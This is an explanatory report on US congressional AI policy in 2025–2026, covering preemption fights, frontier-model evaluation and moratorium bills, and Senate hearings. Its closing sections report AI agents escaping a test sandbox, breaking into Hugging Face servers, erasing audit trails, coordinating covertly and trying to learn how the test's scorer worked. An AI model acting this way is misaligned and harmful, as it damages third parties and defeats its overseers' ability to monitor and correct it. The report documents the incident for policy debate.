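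Microsoft and Meta made the moratorium their top priority, and White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). The opponents were more varied. Cantwell's account, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, lists 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress. On June 11 the committee's Democrats asked for a markup of its part of the budget bill. A week later Cantwell held an online discussion with Tennessee Republican Marsha Blackburn and the attorneys general of their states. Parents whose children had died after online harm also asked senators to drop the provision.

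At the end of June, Cruz and Blackburn agreed on a weaker, five-year version. Cruz said it protected children and creative artists, and that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement", according to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*. Blackburn backed out on the evening of June 30. She said in a statement to MeriTalk that the text could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". Cruz blamed outside interests for the collapse.

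That night Blackburn, Cantwell, Susan Collins (R-Maine) and Ed Markey (D-Massachusetts) submitted an amendment to remove the moratorium altogether, as Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) reported. Its operative text was "Strike section 40012." The Senate was holding a 27-hour "vote-a-rama", a series of votes on amendments to a budget bill. Early on July 1 it adopted the amendment 99 to 1. Thom Tillis (R-North Carolina) cast the only vote to keep the moratorium. Cruz withdrew his compromise and voted to strike his own provision. The Senate passed the rest of the budget bill 51 to 50 later that day, with the vice president breaking the tie, and it became law on July 4, according to Inside Privacy.

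### What the 99 votes meant

The 99–1 margin exaggerates the Senate's opposition to preemption. Cruz had promoted the moratorium for weeks, yet he was among the 99 senators who voted to remove it. Once Blackburn withdrew her support for the compromise, the provision was going to lose, and other Republicans had little to gain from defending it. Cruz claimed that the compromise could have "passed easily" if she had kept supporting it, but the Senate never voted on it. Republicans held 53 seats, so Cruz could have lost only three Republican votes if every Democrat opposed him. More than half of the country's Republican governors opposed the original version.

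Blackburn didn't reject preemption in principle either. She told MeriTalk that Congress could not block state laws "until" it had passed federal laws that override them, and named the Kids Online Safety Act and an online privacy law. Cantwell welcomed the chance to work on a federal framework. Both objected to removing state protections before anything had replaced them.

The vote is even weaker evidence of what senators thought about catastrophic risk. When Cantwell explained what states could now do, she named robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars. Blackburn talked about children and artists. A senator could vote to strike the moratorium because of any of these issues, or to protect broadband grants, without having an opinion on whether a frontier model might help someone build a weapon.

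Even so, the result mattered for frontier AI, because states were the ones making rules for it. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) notes that California and New York have since required frontier developers to report on their safety practices. Under Cruz's version, both states could still have passed those laws, but enforcing them might have cost them broadband money. The federal duties of companies training large models stayed the same, since the vote only removed a clause from a bill.

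### The Hawley-Blumenthal evaluation bill

On September 29, 2025, two years after publishing their framework, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025). Their stated purpose was to base any later regulation on "empirical testing" by the Energy Department. The bill would require the department to open an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program within 90 days of enactment.

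A developer would have to take part if it used more than 10^26 operations to train a system. "Developer" covers anyone who designs, owns or substantially modifies such a system for commerce, and also a company that has only taken steps to start the training run. This closes the loophole for internal use in the Romney group's 2024 bill, but the threshold has the same weakness as Romney's. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it.

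On request, the developer would have to give the department the system's code, training data, weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and details of its design. Anyone who failed to participate or to provide this material could not lawfully deploy the system. Deployment would mean giving anyone outside the company access to the system, including by publishing a model for download. The fine for breaking either rule would be "not less than $1,000,000 per day", with no upper limit. Romney's bill capped the fine at that amount.

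#### No passing grade

The ban on deployment is narrower than it looks, because the text requires participation without defining it and sets no standard that a model must meet, though Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* described the bill as forcing developers to submit their models for testing before release.

If a company hands over everything the department asks for, and testers find that its model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, the department must give the company a formal report on the risk and recommend ways to contain it. The bill does not let the department forbid the release. Romney's review office could have done so. An energy secretary might argue that a company hasn't participated until the tests are finished, and so must delay the release until then. The company's lawyers could reply that the program only has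 to "offer" testing.

The testers would look for a much broader range of risks than under Romney's bill. Hawley and Blumenthal listed loss of control as well as misuse, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming behavior", in which a system deceives its operators, for instance by hiding what it can do. They also included a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets, which reflects Hawley's older worries about corporate power.

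The bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario may be too broad to be useful. It covers a system that subverts attempts to shut it down, but also one that merely "behaves contrary to its instruction". A chatbot that writes 300 words when its operator asked for 200 would meet that description. Only the last item in the definition, a catch-all for unpredictable behavior, mentions harm to humanity. Testers would need their own scale to separate annoying failures from dangerous ones, or they would report an incident for nearly every model.

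#### Superintelligence and the permanent plan

The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has all of the following characteristics, or that someone could easily modify to have them:

- it can work autonomously for long stretches, in open-ended settings and toward broad goals;
- it can match or exceed human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks;
- it can potentially change its own functions in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight".

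Superintelligence usually means AI well beyond human ability. The bill's definition would include a system that only equals people, provided it might also escape their control, but exclude any system that could not modify itself, however capable. The words "potentially" and "plausibly" give officials room to act on a warning sign, but two careful testers could easily disagree about whether the same model qualifies. Their finding would have no automatic consequences, because the definition affects only what the department must study and advise on.

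If superintelligence seemed likely, the department would have to develop options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization". Within 360 days of enactment, the secretary would also send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, based on the test results. The plan would have to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, propose ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing continuously, and suggest whether Congress should create a new agency. The secretary would update it every year until the program ended after seven years.

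In 2023 the two senators had called for licensing. Two years later they proposed that the energy secretary recommend how to do it. The 2025 version was weaker in substance, but it had clauses that a committee could amend and pass. It also kept the final decision with Congress, which suited Hawley, who had said in 2023 that industries usually capture their regulators.

Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a commentary from an industrial safety blog, objected that compulsory disclosure backed by fines makes the program "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into active regulation. The prediction is plausible, and the sponsors might not deny it, since they ordered a plan for such regulation. The blog also pointed out that the bill provides no new money, which is a more serious practical problem because good red-teaming takes scarce experts and a great deal of computing.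 Romney's bill had authorized $50 million. S. 2938 also lets the department collect the weights of every leading model without setting security rules for the copies, so it could create a new target for spies.

The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chaired. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025) still listed the referral as the bill's latest action in June 2026, three months before the sponsors asked congressional leaders for a vote.

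### Cruz's SANDBOX Act

Cruz had introduced his own bill, the *SANDBOX Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), on September 10, nineteen days before S. 2938. A regulatory sandbox lets companies test products under relaxed rules while officials watch. The bill would let companies ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to waive or change federal rules that stood in the way of an AI product. It covers agency rules and guidance, but not statutes passed by Congress.

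A company selling software that reads medical scans, for example, could seek a waiver from a Food and Drug Administration rule. It would have to explain the benefits, the foreseeable risks and how it would reduce them. The White House office would forward the application within 14 days, and the agency would have 90 days to decide, with one possible 30-day extension. If the agency missed the deadline, the office would presume the agency had no objection. If the agency refused, the company could appeal to the office's director, who could overrule the agency. The director could also propose waivers without a company's request.

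Each waiver would last two years, and a company could renew it four times, for ten years in all. The director would have to grant a renewal unless circumstances had materially changed or the company had broken its agreement and failed to correct the problem. Companies would have 72 hours to report any incident that harmed consumers, and injured customers could still sue. Every year the director would send Congress a list of rules to amend or repeal, and Congress could take up the list under a fast procedure that limits House debate to two hours.

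According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*, Cruz argued that China would shape the world's AI if the United States fell behind, and that "outdated or inflexible federal rules" were holding American developers back. He said a sandbox would give entrepreneurs "room to breathe", according to IAPP. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Unveils SANDBOX Act to Ease Federal AI Rules* reported that Kratsios, testifying on the day Cruz introduced the bill, argued that companies need clear and certain rules. The US Chamber of Commerce endorsed the bill.

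| | S. 2938 | SANDBOX Act |
|---|---|---|
| Run by | Energy Department | White House science office |
| Who takes part | Developers above 10^26 operations must | Any company may apply |
| Effect on companies | New duty to supply models and data | Relief from existing rules for up to ten years |
| Penalty | At least $1 million a day | Loss of the waiver |
| Yearly report to Congress | Plan for overseeing advanced AI | Rules to amend or repeal |
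| Program ends after | 7 years | 12 years |

Both bills would have Congress learn from experience before it settled on permanent rules. Hawley and Blumenthal expected testing to show which safeguards were missing, while Cruz expected waivers to show which were unnecessary. But a rule that prevents a rare catastrophe will look useless in most two-year trials, because the catastrophe will usually not happen in that time anyway. Few federal rules in 2025 dealt with frontier models at all, however, so Cruz's bill would mostly have affected ordinary products such as medical software.

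Congress could have passed both bills. A sandbox waiver might then have suspended rules the Energy Department wrote for its testing program, but not the duty to participate, because that duty would be in the statute.

### The laws that did pass

Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on May 19, 2025. The law makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic forgeries made with AI, and requires websites to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, sponsored it. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent and the House by 409 to 2.

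The law had advantages that the frontier bills lacked. Victims of the conduct it covered, many of them teenage girls, could tell senators what had happened to them. The sponsors did not have to estimate the odds of a future disaster or set a computing threshold. They put an existing agency, the Federal Trade Commission, in charge, and placed the duties on people who post images and sites that host them. Developers could go on training models as before. Civil liberties groups warned that websites might delete lawful material to be safe, but few members wanted to vote against the bill on those grounds. Melania Trump campaigned for it, so its supporters had no reason to fear a veto.

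#### The Pentagon's committee on future AI

Basumallik and colleagues count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the defense act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025. Section 1535, the most forward-looking of them, began as a separate bill from Mike Rounds, one of the hosts of Schumer's forums. The U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), which he introduced in July, proposed an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". Negotiators kept his deadline but gave the committee a vaguer name, the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee.

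AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces the section, which required the secretary of defense to set up the committee by April 1, 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it, and the other members include the second-in-command of each military service. The committee must write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including any that approach or achieve artificial general intelligence. It must also forecast which technologies might lead to such systems, study whether adversaries are pursuing them, and plan defenses.

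It must also work out how people could override such systems, and write guardrails that preserve "appropriate human decision making". Congress qualified the second task with the words "to the extent practical", which give the Pentagon considerable discretion. The committee must meet at least every three months and report to the defense committees in Congress by January 31, 2027. The department must publish the unclassified part of the report. The committee's mandate ends on December 31, 2027.

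As of June 30, 2026, three months after the deadline, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public document showing whether the committee existed or had met. The Pentagon may still have met the deadline, since the law doesn't require it to announce the committee's creation or meetings. But Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own, and even if the committee started on time, it might meet only three or four times before its report is due. Its members are among the busiest people in the department and may hand the work to subordinates.

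On March 3, 2026, Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for a staff briefing within 60 days. In the letter, published as the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), he asked whether AI could become so good at AI research that progress would suddenly accelerate. If so, he also asked whether one country could gain a lasting lead and whether the United States could detect a secret Chinese effort. Banks treated this process, known as recursive self-improvement, mainly as a way the United States could lose a race with China, while Hickenlooper, eight months later, treated it as something the Senate should consider banning.

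Hegseth may not make the committee's work on risk a priority. In a January 9 memo on AI strategy, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, he wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Other sections deal with AI the Pentagon already buys or uses. Section 1533 requires a standard way to assess the Pentagon's models, but not until June 2027, and the mandatory assessments cover only systems with at least 500 users a year, so a powerful model used by a small team could be exempt. Section 1513 comes closest to regulating developers. It orders security standards against dangers such as theft and tampering. Lawfare reports that these standards will become requirements in the relevant procurement contracts, so a company can avoid them by not selling to the Pentagon.

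#### What negotiators left out

House Republican leaders had tried to revive preemption by adding it to the same defense bill, but the compromise text that negotiators published on December 7 did not override state AI laws. Members of both parties had objected, as they had in July, and a fight over preemption could have endangered the whole bill.

Negotiators also dropped the GAIN AI Act, a measure from Banks and Elizabeth Warren that the Senate had included in its October version. It would have required chipmakers to offer their most advanced AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. Supporters saw it as a way to slow Chinese AI without banning sales completely. Nvidia, the leading maker of such chips, lobbied against it and said exports were not causing a shortage for American customers. Senators returned to chip controls when they began work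 on the next defense bill.

### Executive Order 14365

On December 11, four days after the compromise text appeared without preemption, Trump signed an order aimed at state AI laws, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He complained of "50 different regulatory regimes" and singled out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which he said might force models to produce false results.

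Trump gave the attorney general 30 days to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The commerce secretary had 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. As far as federal law allowed, states on that list would lose access to broadband money left over after the networks were paid for. Other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their grants. Cruz had proposed much the same funding condition in June, and the Senate had removed it by 99 votes to 1. Trump, however, was limited to the discretion existing statutes gave his agencies.

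Two parts of the order directly concern frontier developers. The commerce secretary's list had to include state laws that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The administration could use that argument against the reporting laws in California and New York, though a court would have to accept it. Trump also told the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. The order does not specify what developers would have to report under that standard or mention catastrophic risk or loss of control.

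A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. He can have the Justice Department sue the state and can withhold some federal money, but the state can fight either action in court and keep enforcing its law unless a judge stops it. The threat can still deter a legislature from passing a new law, since a long lawsuit or a lost grant costs money even if the state eventually wins.

Trump acknowledged that he needed Congress for a lasting result. He told two advisers to draft a bill for a single national framework, and promised that it would not override state laws on child safety, data centers and the states' own use of AI. The child safety exemption met one of the objections that had defeated Cruz's compromise. He did not exempt state laws on catastrophic risk. The bill would have to get past a filibuster, unless Republicans could fit it into another budget bill.

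## Extinction risk in senators' speeches, January to August 2026

In an August 2026 letter, Bernie Sanders asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause AI development. "Stop building machines that humans cannot control," he told them, according to Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026). A year earlier he had talked about AI mainly as a threat to jobs. Other senators worried more about hacking, military misuse or a Chinese lead, and proposed narrower remedies. The White House asked Congress for a single national standard and ruled out licensing.

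### From jobs to loss of control

Sanders came to AI through his campaign against the political power of billionaires. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders’s New, Necessary, Bold Act* called his work on AI a natural outgrowth of that campaign, since Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg featured in both. In October 2025 he released a report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs within a decade, according to his office's *Sanders and ‘Godfather of AI’ to Discuss the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The next month, in *The extraordinary opportunities and dangers that AI and robotics pose*, he asked, "Who will control this technology? Who will benefit from it?" He seemed to take it for granted that somebody could control AI.

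Yet he had already heard from people who doubted that. In a mid-2025 interview with Gizmodo, mostly about jobs, he said some very knowledgeable people feared that AI would come to dominate society. "It may be able to control us," he said. Two hours before the interview, he had spoken by phone with one of the world's leading AI experts, whom he would not name and who shared his concern. Someone he had spoken to the day before was less worried.

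On November 18, 2025, Sanders interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for foundational work on machine learning, before an audience at Georgetown University. Both men argued that AI could hit working-class people hardest, and Sanders contended that it was making inequality worse, according to Georgetown's student newspaper, The Hoya. By December he had told a television interviewer that Hinton expected AI to be smarter than people soon, so the fear of AI running the world was "not quite so outrageous", Fox News' *Sanders rails against AI* reported. But when he called on December 16 for a national halt to data-center construction, he cited jobs and children's development as his reasons, according to Davidson (2025), in *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*.

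Sanders was still emphasizing economics when he went to California in February 2026. In his office's *Sanders to Meet with AI Leaders in California*, he complained that a handful of billionaires were making decisions "behind closed doors" while working people had no voice. At Stanford on February 20, after several days of meetings, he called this the "most dangerous moment in the modern history of this country". Gambino's *‘Slow this thing down’* reports that the dangers he described there were mass unemployment and people relying on AI for emotional support. He also said that AI and robotics were "neither good nor bad". Neither he nor Ro Khanna, the Democrat who represents Silicon Valley in the House, would say which executives they had met, though Khanna described them as "senior leaders" at the most prominent companies.

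Five days later, Sanders told the Senate that AI threatened jobs, democracy, emotional well-being, children and the nature of warfare. He also warned that superintelligent AI might become independent of people. "In other words, human beings could actually lose control over the planet," he said. He criticized Musk, Bezos and Zuckerberg by name in the speech, according to *Bernie Sanders Targets Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg In Senate Speech* (Gairola, 2026).

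In February, Senator Bernie Sanders had mentioned loss of control at the end of a list. On April 29 he held a whole panel at the Capitol on the existential threat from AI, and said that the richest people in the world were building "a runaway train with no brakes", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026). Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that he followed the August letter with a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, which he announced on September 3.

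Sanders continued to make the economic argument. In June, Cappelletti and Kim (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman’s private one-hour meeting* that he and Altman had discussed public ownership of AI.

### What Sanders credits to other people

At least three times, Sanders has attributed his fear of losing control of AI to particular conversations. He mentioned the unnamed expert in 2025 and the Georgetown event that December. According to his office's *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, he said when he launched the bill in March 2026 that leading scientists had told him AI operating beyond human control would be "a profound threat to the very survival of the human race". These remarks are fairly good evidence that researchers influenced him, although politicians also cite experts to lend weight to views they already hold.

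The California trip may have strengthened the fear he expressed in his Senate speech, but it can't have been the source, because he had voiced the same fear the year before. The case for the trip's influence rests on timing, since he gave the speech five days after the Stanford event. At Stanford he had talked about work and loneliness, and nobody has said what the executives told him.

Many of the people Sanders chose to consult were already alarmed. By late March he had posted a video of experts discussing how AI could lead to human extinction, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The New Republic reported that in one of his videos he interviewed a former OpenAI employee and officials from MIRI, whose chief executive had spoken at Schumer's doomsday forum. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, who also encourages online creators to warn about rogue AI, appeared in a viral Sanders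 video on the subject, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April. David Krueger, a University of Montreal professor on the April panel, had helped organize a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters, where he said that humanity had "sleepwalked closer and closer to suicide", according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. Sanders will hear the strongest case for alarm from these people, but he may not hear why other researchers reject it.

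Some critics on the left find the change baffling. Bender and Hanna (2026), in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, an episode of their podcast on AI hype, called it a "descent into doomerism", and the speakers said nobody they had asked knew the cause. Public opinion may partly explain it. Sanders told The New Republic about a Quinnipiac University poll in which 55 percent of Americans, including a majority of Republicans, said AI would do more harm than good in their lives. A warning about human survival can reach voters who dislike his views on health care or taxes.

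### The data-center moratorium bill

Sanders introduced S. 4214 on March 25, without a cosponsor. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, described it as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026). But under the bill's text, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), companies could keep training models in their existing data centers. The bill would bar anyone from building or upgrading AI data centers from the day of enactment.

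The bill defines an AI data center in two ways. The first covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. The second covers any site with a capacity above 20 megawatts that either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cools its hardware with liquid. A bank with a 25-megawatt, liquid-cooled facility could therefore not expand it, even if the bank had never trained a model.

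To end the freeze, Congress would have to pass one or more laws that did all of the following and expressly terminated the moratorium:

- made the federal government review and approve AI products before release, to ensure among other things that they did not threaten "the future of humanity";
- prevented AI from displacing workers and shared the companies' wealth with the public;
- ensured that new data centers did not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, received no subsidies, created union jobs and had the consent of nearby communities.

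Only the first item has much to do with extinction. Even if Congress enacted the strictest licensing law that any witness asked for in 2023, construction would have to wait until senators also agreed on a jobs policy, electricity prices and union labor. Combining these conditions would give Sanders a lot of leverage, because gridlock, which usually favors the companies, would keep the ban in place under his bill. It also gives anyone who objects to one item on his economic agenda a reason to oppose the whole bill.

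Much of the older argument remained in the bill's findings and reporting rules. The first list of findings cites ten people, nine of them businessmen, and six of the entries are about automation or lost jobs. Only Hinton gives odds of extinction, a "10 to 20 percent chance" that AI will "wipe us out". This is his personal estimate, and the bill does not explain how he reached it. The list also quotes Musk's line about "summoning the demon", which senators had discussed at their first AI hearing in 2016. The energy secretary would publish quarterly reports on each data center, covering water, noise, wages, cooling chemicals and seven other subjects, but not what the models inside could do. The secretary could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and withhold future permits from violators, but the bill sets no fine.

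Khanna, who had shared the stage with Sanders at Stanford, wanted to "steer" AI rather than impose a moratorium, and to have data centers use renewable energy and less water. But at another event with Sanders, he called AI's escape from human control "a real risk", according to Common Dreams.

The New Republic gave the bill little chance of passing and reported that Sanders mainly wanted to start a conversation. The Senate referred the bill to Ted Cruz's Commerce Committee. By August it had gone no further, though House members had introduced a matching bill on June 24, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

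### Would losing to China be worse?

Cruz warned of a different danger, writing on March 20 that "under no circumstances can we let China win the AI race". He argued that victory would give an adversary a powerful tool that it could use for "global surveillance and control". He credited the president's policies and cited no scientist. He wanted Congress to pass a national standard, protect children and free speech, and create regulatory sandboxes like those in his 2025 bill. John Cornyn, a Texas Republican who wanted American forces to have the advantage over China, said that month that the country was in many races with its adversaries, "but AI is one we cannot afford to lose". Jim Banks had asked the Pentagon about a similar danger in his March letter.

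The argument that a pause is dangerous because the other side may not pause came up again when Sanders invited two researchers in China, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, to join his April panel by video, alongside Krueger and Max Tegmark. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused him of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI". Bessent argued that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any other nation set the global standard, according to Responsible Statecraft. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen also criticized the invitation. Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with President Xi Jinping, leading scientists from the two countries could do the same, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). The next week, The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House and Beijing were considering AI as a topic for the coming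 Trump-Xi summit, according to Pekingnology, a newsletter on China.

Sanders's bill addresses the race argument by requiring the commerce secretary to ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centers or large-scale training to any country without laws comparable to those he wanted for the United States. Few countries, if any, require local consent, union jobs, wealth-sharing and government approval of models, so the ban would probably cover Britain and Japan as well as China. It would slow countries that depend on American hardware, but China could still use its own chips and any hardware it had already bought.

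S. 4214 also goes further than some of the people it quotes, because its American freeze would begin at once, whatever China did. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing too. Dario Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries also did. Cruz could fairly cite both men in support of his own position.

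Cruz and Sanders disagree most deeply about whether the winner of the race would control what it had built. Cruz assumes in his warning that it would. If advanced AI does remain a tool, it matters enormously who owns it, and a pause by one country could be a serious mistake. Sanders assumes that control may fail, and if nobody can control the most capable systems, it hardly matters which country builds one first. Evidence about Chinese progress therefore cannot settle their argument, but better evidence on whether developers can keep advanced models under control might.

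### The March framework and Executive Order 14409

Cruz made his statement on the day the White House published its legislative framework, which Trump had promised in his December order on state AI laws. The framework called on Congress to preempt those laws broadly and not to create a new federal regulator. Its supporters in the Senate also praised it for protecting children and free speech. People who worry about frontier AI complained that it ignored the dangers they feared.

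California and New York had begun to require safety reports from frontier developers. If a federal law preempted those requirements without replacing them or creating a regulator, developers would have fewer legal obligations than before. Sanders and Cruz therefore wanted nearly opposite things from a national law. But the administration still needed a bill and 60 votes for it in the Senate.

The framework also left out government contracts, through which agencies can regulate AI companies without a new law. In March the General Services Administration, which runs much of the government's purchasing, was taking comments on a draft contract clause for AI vendors. Such terms can change what a company does as much as a statute can, but Congress does not vote on them, and a company that objects has fewer ways to appeal.

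In Executive Order 14409, Trump ruled out mandatory licensing of new models before release and rejected what the order calls overly burdensome regulation. The order also included measures on national security risks, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Congress could still pass a licensing law, but the order suggests that Trump would probably veto it. The federal approval that Sanders demanded as a condition for ending his moratorium would effectively be a license.

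### Narrower dangers, narrower bills

Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, released a wide-ranging Framework for America's AI Future in July. Of the main proposals that Crowell & Moring described in November, the SAFE AI Act is the most closely related to catastrophic risk. It would create a process, led by NIST, to test and verify AI models, and it would prohibit software meant to bypass their safety controls.

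Both parts respond to concerns from 2023, when Amodei asked senators for better tests and Bengio warned that people could strip the protections from downloadable models. A ban on bypass software would be easiest to enforce against companies that sell it openly. It would do less to stop a skilled person from retraining a downloaded model at home. Congress would also have to exempt testers who try to defeat a model's controls in order to improve them. How the testing fits with Trump's order depends on what happens when a model fails. The administration might accept the testing if developers could release a failed model anyway, but if they couldn't, NIST would be issuing licenses.

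Most of Warner's other measures that summer concerned work and commerce. His AI AGENT Act would let verified AI agents onto major online platforms as long as the agents acted in the consumer's interest and protected personal data. A National Workforce Transition Fund would pay for retraining, tuition and grants to employers who keep their staff. He also introduced a data center bill that, unlike Sanders's moratorium, would allow construction to continue. He wanted owners to disclose their emissions, energy use and water use, and to meet efficiency standards in return for tax benefits.

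In March, Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act in response to a dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department over the military's demand for unrestricted use of the company's models. The bill would require a human in any decision to launch nuclear weapons and restrict the department's use of AI to monitor people in the United States. It would also write into law an existing Pentagon rule that autonomous weapons need "appropriate levels of human judgment" before they use lethal force. The defense secretary could waive that rule for up to a year at a time in extraordinary circumstances, and the department would decide what level of judgment was appropriate. The nuclear provision is much firmer, but it would still allow a person to launch a nuclear weapon on an AI system's advice.

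Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking incidents. Hawley had favored lawsuits since 2023. His 2025 evaluation bill covered a much wider range of dangers than this one.

| Senator | Danger addressed | Proposal | When it would apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders | Loss of control, lost jobs, higher bills | Freeze on data centers until Congress passes new laws | Before construction |
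| Cruz | China winning the AI race | National standard, regulatory sandboxes | While companies develop and sell AI |
| Warner | Unsafe models and tools that defeat their controls | Testing led by NIST, ban on bypass software | When a model is tested or someone offers such software |
| Slotkin | Military misuse of AI | Limits on weapons and domestic monitoring | When the Pentagon uses AI |
| Hawley and Murphy | Hacking by AI agents | Right to sue developers and operators | After an attack |

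The Hawley-Murphy bill would be easiest to apply to an incident like the July break-in by AI agents, where the victim and the developer were both known. The prospect of damages might also push companies to test their agents more carefully. But this deterrent works only if a company expects to survive the harm and be able to pay for it. Most victims would go uncompensated if a catastrophe were large enough to bankrupt the developer, and no lawsuit would be possible after the outcome Sanders warned about.

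## The briefings and hearings of September 2026

In September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers, senators held a closed briefing and a public hearing on whether people can keep control of AI. Bernie Sanders arranged the briefing, and only one Republican senator came. Josh Hawley chaired the hearing, which ended without agreement on what to do next.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

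In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity research escaped their controlled environment, reached the internet and exploited weaknesses in the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code. They got into dozens of servers and obtained data and credentials, according to Mint's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns humans running out of time*. NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* reported that they also tried to erase their audit trails.

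On August 26, OpenAI and two outside research groups published reports on the attack. One of the groups, a nonprofit called METR that studies frontier models, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test's scoring program worked. This fits the failure that Stuart Russell described to senators in 2023, in which a system does harm by pursuing a badly chosen goal, and nothing in the finding suggests a plan to take power.

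Senator Sanders's office quoted several stranger messages, including "We should obey collective" and "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Such messages are good evidence that the agents were coordinating, but weaker evidence of what they valued, because language models learn from human writing, which includes plenty of fiction about machines.

Sanders's office said OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Ten House members from both parties said it took roughly a week in a letter to their leaders, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to July 11 to 13 and the discovery to July 20, which supports the House members' figure unless Sanders was counting from an earlier stage of the escape. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on July 16, four days before OpenAI worked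 out that its own agents were probably responsible.

More incidents came to light over the summer. OpenAI disclosed that several other companies had also been victims, according to Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI's models had also hijacked a German wiki for two months. That same week in September, six research groups said the agents had passed messages through at least ten other previously undisclosed sites.

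### Coxon's resignation and the calls to slow down

Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in early September because he thought neither company was taking the dangers of AI seriously. In a widely shared post on X, he suggested that a pause in development could be a solution (Curi, 2026, *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*). He wrote that the two companies were speeding toward "superhuman systems that can hack anything" (Sanger and Volz, *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*).

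Coxon's warning carried weight because he had worked at both companies. But his resignation mostly showed what one employee thought of his employers, and senators could learn more about what the models do from METR's report.

Other insiders had asked for a slowdown, or for the means to make one possible. In July, more than 1,100 scientists and senior employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow the most advanced development. They wrote that society might need "the option to buy time", a more cautious request than a pause. In a 3,800-word essay on September 12, Dario Amodei of Anthropic went further and called for a global slowdown. Sam Altman supported him, and Elon Musk posted, "Dario is right."

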